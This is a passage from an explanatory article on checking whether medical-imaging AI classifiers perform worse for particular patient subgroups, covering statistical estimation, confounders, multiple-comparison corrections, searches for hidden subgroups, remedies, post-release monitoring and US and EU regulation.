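estimate = w × subgroup's own sensitivity + (1 − w) × average sensitivity,

with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²). Here τ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity between subgroups. Take a subgroup in which the model catches 14 of 20 diseased patients (0.70), while the average is 0.90 and τ is 0.05. The standard error is about 0.10, so w is 0.19 and the estimate is 0.86. If the model had caught 140 of 200, the estimate would be 0.76.

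When a body type is rare, borrowing data from other types pulls its estimated accuracy towards the average, which can hide a real failure. Borrowing makes sense only where there is reason to expect similar results. A 5-month-old's chest is much like a 6-month-old's, so it is sensible to fit a curve of sensitivity against age in months, which uses data from neighbouring ages to estimate each one. There is much less reason to use data from hands with Noonan syndrome to estimate sensitivity for hands with achondroplasia. In either case, the report should show the raw counts next to the estimate.

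### Comparing like with like

A confounder is a factor tied to both the subgroup and the error rate. It can make anatomy look like the cause of the errors when it is not. In the tests on faces, a different mix of disorders was enough to reverse which group the classifier seemed to do better on.

The direction of the X-ray beam can have a similar effect. In the Stanford test, sensitivity was 0.59 when the beam passed from back to front and 0.46 when it passed from front to back, the usual direction at the bedside. Suppose that 90% of heavy patients' X-rays and 50% of other patients' run from front to back, and that body size itself has no effect. Expected sensitivity would be

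- heavy patients: 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.473
- other patients: 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.525

so beam direction alone would produce a gap of about 5 points. To remove it, the tester calculates sensitivity separately for each direction and then averages the two in the same proportions for both groups. Disease severity, hospital and equipment call for the same treatment where the records allow it.

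If fat makes heavy patients' images noisier, matching images by noise removes part of the effect under study. The performance gap without matching shows how well the tool serves patients, and the gap with matching helps to find the cause, so both are worth publishing.

Validators should measure both gaps in sensitivity and specificity at the threshold staff will use, as well as in AUROC, because groups with the same AUROC can differ in sensitivity. In the Stanford test, AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients, but sensitivity was 0.60 and 0.43, respectively.

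### Correcting for many comparisons

If 20 subgroups have no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual level of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which makes false findings unlikely but requires larger samples. With ten comparisons, the number of diseased patients needed to detect a difference in sensitivity between 0.90 and 0.80 rises from about 200 to about 330 per group.

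The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, rather than the chance of making any false finding. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / m, and treats the results up to that rank as findings. Bonferroni suits a short list of subgroups chosen in advance, where a positive result could take a product off the market, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a wider search for differences to investigate further.

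Even with either correction, a non-significant gap is not evidence that the model works. A stricter rule is to set a minimum beforehand, such as a sensitivity of 0.80, and to pass the model for a subgroup only if the subgroup's whole confidence interval lies above it. The classifier that caught 18 of 20 affected infants would fail because its interval extends below 0.80, and its developer would have to test more affected infants before it could pass.

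### Searching for subgroups nobody named

A planned list can include only the traits that somebody thought of and recorded. In the October 2026 study already mentioned, Bissoto and colleagues therefore also looked for groups in the images themselves:

1. They passed each image through CLIP, a network trained on ordinary photographs and their captions, which turned it into a list of numbers.
2. They added the heart classifier's own score for the image.
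3. They fitted a mixture model to a validation set, which sorted the images into groups.
4. They used the fitted model to assign separate test images to these groups.
5. They measured performance in each group and checked which recorded traits were unusually common there.

The mixture model treats the images as a set of overlapping clouds. It adjusts the clouds to make the observed images as probable as possible, scoring each image by

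Σ P(group) × P(CLIP numbers given group) × P(classifier's score given group)^γ.

A larger γ makes the groups depend more on the classifier's score and less on appearance.

The search produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 test images. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across subgroups based on recorded traits. The group with the lowest sensitivity had an unusually large share of males and patients with a high BMI. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the whole test set. The width of the confidence interval implies that the group had only about 35 images showing an enlarged heart and that the network flagged three or four of them.

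This result is worth following up, but it doesn't establish that the network performs poorly on heavy men. The AUROC difference was not significant after correction. Among all patients with a BMI over 40, sensitivity was 0.47, the same as in the whole test set, so a high BMI alone can't explain the result. When the team replaced CLIP with a similar network trained on biomedical images, none of the new groups was linked to BMI, although one made up of older patients had a sensitivity of 0.17. A direct test would measure sensitivity in all men above a BMI threshold fixed in advance, at another hospital.

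Only one of the 15 groups had a significantly different AUROC, at 0.67. The network had given almost every image in that group a high score, and specificity was 0.02. This is partly a result of the method, which uses the classifier's score to help form the groups, so some groups will consist mainly of high scores and have low specificity. AUROC also tends to fall when a group covers a narrow range of scores. The comparison with recorded traits therefore probably exaggerates how much the search adds. This objection applies less to the group with many heavy men, whose specificity (0.95) was close to the overall figure (0.94).

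To test the search, Bissoto and colleagues added bright lines and a hospital tag to some of the images, and the search separated every combination of the two marks. Such marks are much easier to detect than a difference in build.

Searching for the worst group also tends to pick out groups that scored badly by chance. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 0.90 in all 15 groups and each group has 35 diseased patients. The worst group would still score only about 0.81 on average, though the same group would average 0.90 on new patients. This team fitted the groups on one set of images and measured them on another, which prevents the search from drawing groups around individual errors, but the worst of 15 results will still tend to look worse than it is.

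### Two other ways to find hidden groups

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to use hidden groups in training. It clusters images by the classifier's internal numbers, excluding the final score, then applies existing fairness methods to the clusters as if they were demographic groups. One such method trains the model to reduce its error in the cluster where it performs worst. Photographs of skin lesions formed seven clusters, in which the share of malignant lesions ranged from 0% to 66%. The clusters matched patients' age and sex poorly.

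Even so, training on the clusters narrowed the average AUROC gap between demographic groups for five of the six methods, from 0.082 to 0.067 with the best one. Masroor and colleagues also prove that a model's average error in any demographic group can't exceed its error in the worst cluster, but the proof assumes that each demographic group is made up of whole clusters. Every one of their skin clusters contains both men and women, so the guarantee doesn't apply to either sex. A cluster with an acceptable average could also hide a body type that the model handles badly.

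The method in *Beyond Metadata*, from July, uses networks to guess named traits, such as age, sex or image quality, from each image. It corrects the guesses using a small set of patients whose traits are recorded. For retinal photographs, a set equal to 2% to 5% of the data brought most of the benefit. Performance on those photographs varied most by age, with an 18-point gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis). For skin lesions, it varied most by the lesion's place on the body, with a 50-point gap.

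Each group found this way has a name that a doctor can check. But inferring who belongs to each group can distort the size of the gap between groups. In one comparison of retinal photographs, the gap was 19 points between the inferred groups and 5 between the true ones. In skin images, the inferred gap was too small, at 11 points instead of 33. The method also ignores groups below a minimum size (20 in one analysis), which avoids very noisy estimates but leaves out the rarest bodies.

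Estimating a named trait from the scan looks like the better starting point for a hospital without reliable BMI records, although the paper didn't test this for BMI. Clustering is more useful for finding problems that nobody suspected. With either approach, a group that turns up is only a hypothesis until someone defines it by a measurement and tests it on new patients.

### Deciding what to do about a failure

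The remedy depends on why the subgroup fails, which the test results can help to establish.

| Result in the subgroup | First remedy to consider |
|---|---|
| Low AUROC, but doctors can see the disease on the images | Retrain with more patients of this kind |
| Normal AUROC, but low sensitivity or specificity | Set a separate threshold |
| Low AUROC, and doctors can't see the disease either | Take another view or use another type of scan |
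| Accurate measurement, wrong diagnosis | Use a reference range that fits the group |
| Too few patients to tell | Refuse these patients or restrict the label |

Finding the cause can take months. In the meantime, Bissoto and colleagues suggest flagging patients like those in the group the classifier fails on, so that a specialist can assess them.

One of their worst-performing groups contained many patients with pacemakers, so they also retrained the network with group DRO, one of the methods tried on the heart scans. Balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance. After any retraining, the developer needs new test patients, because the ones who revealed the problem have already influenced the model.

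Setting a new threshold takes less work, but it cannot make up for a low AUROC. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.77 would have to flag about 59% of healthy patients to catch 90% of diseased ones.

Software can reject certain patients' images, as BoneXpert does. A rule based on a measurement, such as giving no result for patients under 24 months old, is more dependable than one based on the classifier's confidence, which can stay high on unfamiliar bodies. Published results should count the rejected images. Suppose a program rejects the images of 40 out of 100 infants with a disease and detects the disease in 54 of the other 60. Its sensitivity is 0.90 among the infants whose images it read but only 0.54 among all 100. A doctor also needs to read the rejected images promptly, or the safeguard will delay those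 patients' diagnosis.

A restricted label has the same purpose but relies on staff to read and follow it, and many labels do not make clear whether a product is suitable for children. Building the limit into the software is safer where the image file records the relevant trait.

### Monitoring after release

A classifier can perform worse when its mix of patients changes, even if the software stays the same. In the earlier example, 5% of patients had an uncommon build and overall sensitivity was 0.904. If the hospital opened a clinic that raised that share to 20%, overall sensitivity would fall to 0.856. A program that looks for unusual images might miss this change, because each image would resemble earlier ones. *Beyond Metadata* cites earlier research showing that such programs can miss harmful changes in the mix of patients. Counting patients by body type each month would reveal the change.

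Tracking errors takes longer, because a hospital that sees three diseased infants a month would need almost four years to reach 139. A running total can give an earlier warning. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, staff add ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69 for each missed case and subtract ln(0.90 / 0.80) = 0.12 for each one caught, never letting the total drop below zero. With an alarm level of 3, five misses in a row would set off the alarm. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.80, the alarm would typically go off after about 60 diseased patients. A lower alarm level would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

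Monitoring also has to include a search for missed cases. If doctors investigate only the patients the classifier flags, many missed cases will never be found and sensitivity will look too high. A second reading of images from a random sample of cleared patients, with extra patients from the rare subgroups, would correct for this.

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends test data that represent the intended patients, and separate results by traits such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of earlier FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups and fewer than 4% gave any information on race or ethnicity.

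The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system is meant for. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and for gaps in the data. *Article 13* requires instructions for use to state the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. Neither article sets a sample size or mentions body type, so developers have considerable room to decide what data are sufficient.

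These requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Products on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some classifiers in use today may therefore never have to meet the requirements.

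The same regulation allows developers and hospitals to process sensitive data, such as a patient's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This removes one obstacle to subgroup testing, although hospitals have no duty to do it.

The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will relax the Act's requirements because medical device law already gives equal protection. Articles 10 and 13 are among those it may relax. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared. That standard covers quality management, so developers still lack an official European standard for judging whether their data are representative.

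Medical devices could also leave this part of the Act. MedTech Europe, an industry body, sought separate treatment for them in the 2026 amendments but failed to get it (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). However, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them from Section A to Section B of the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Articles 10 and 13 do not apply directly to products in Section B, so any duty to provide subgroup evidence would have to come from medical device law.

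The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in December 2024, are voluntary but closer to the procedure described here. Under them, creators of health datasets should document which groups are included and which are missing. Developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance in the setting where the tool will be used, and report results for them. A developer could apply this to body types, for example by naming infants under 24 months and patients with a BMI over 40 as groups at risk before the test begins.
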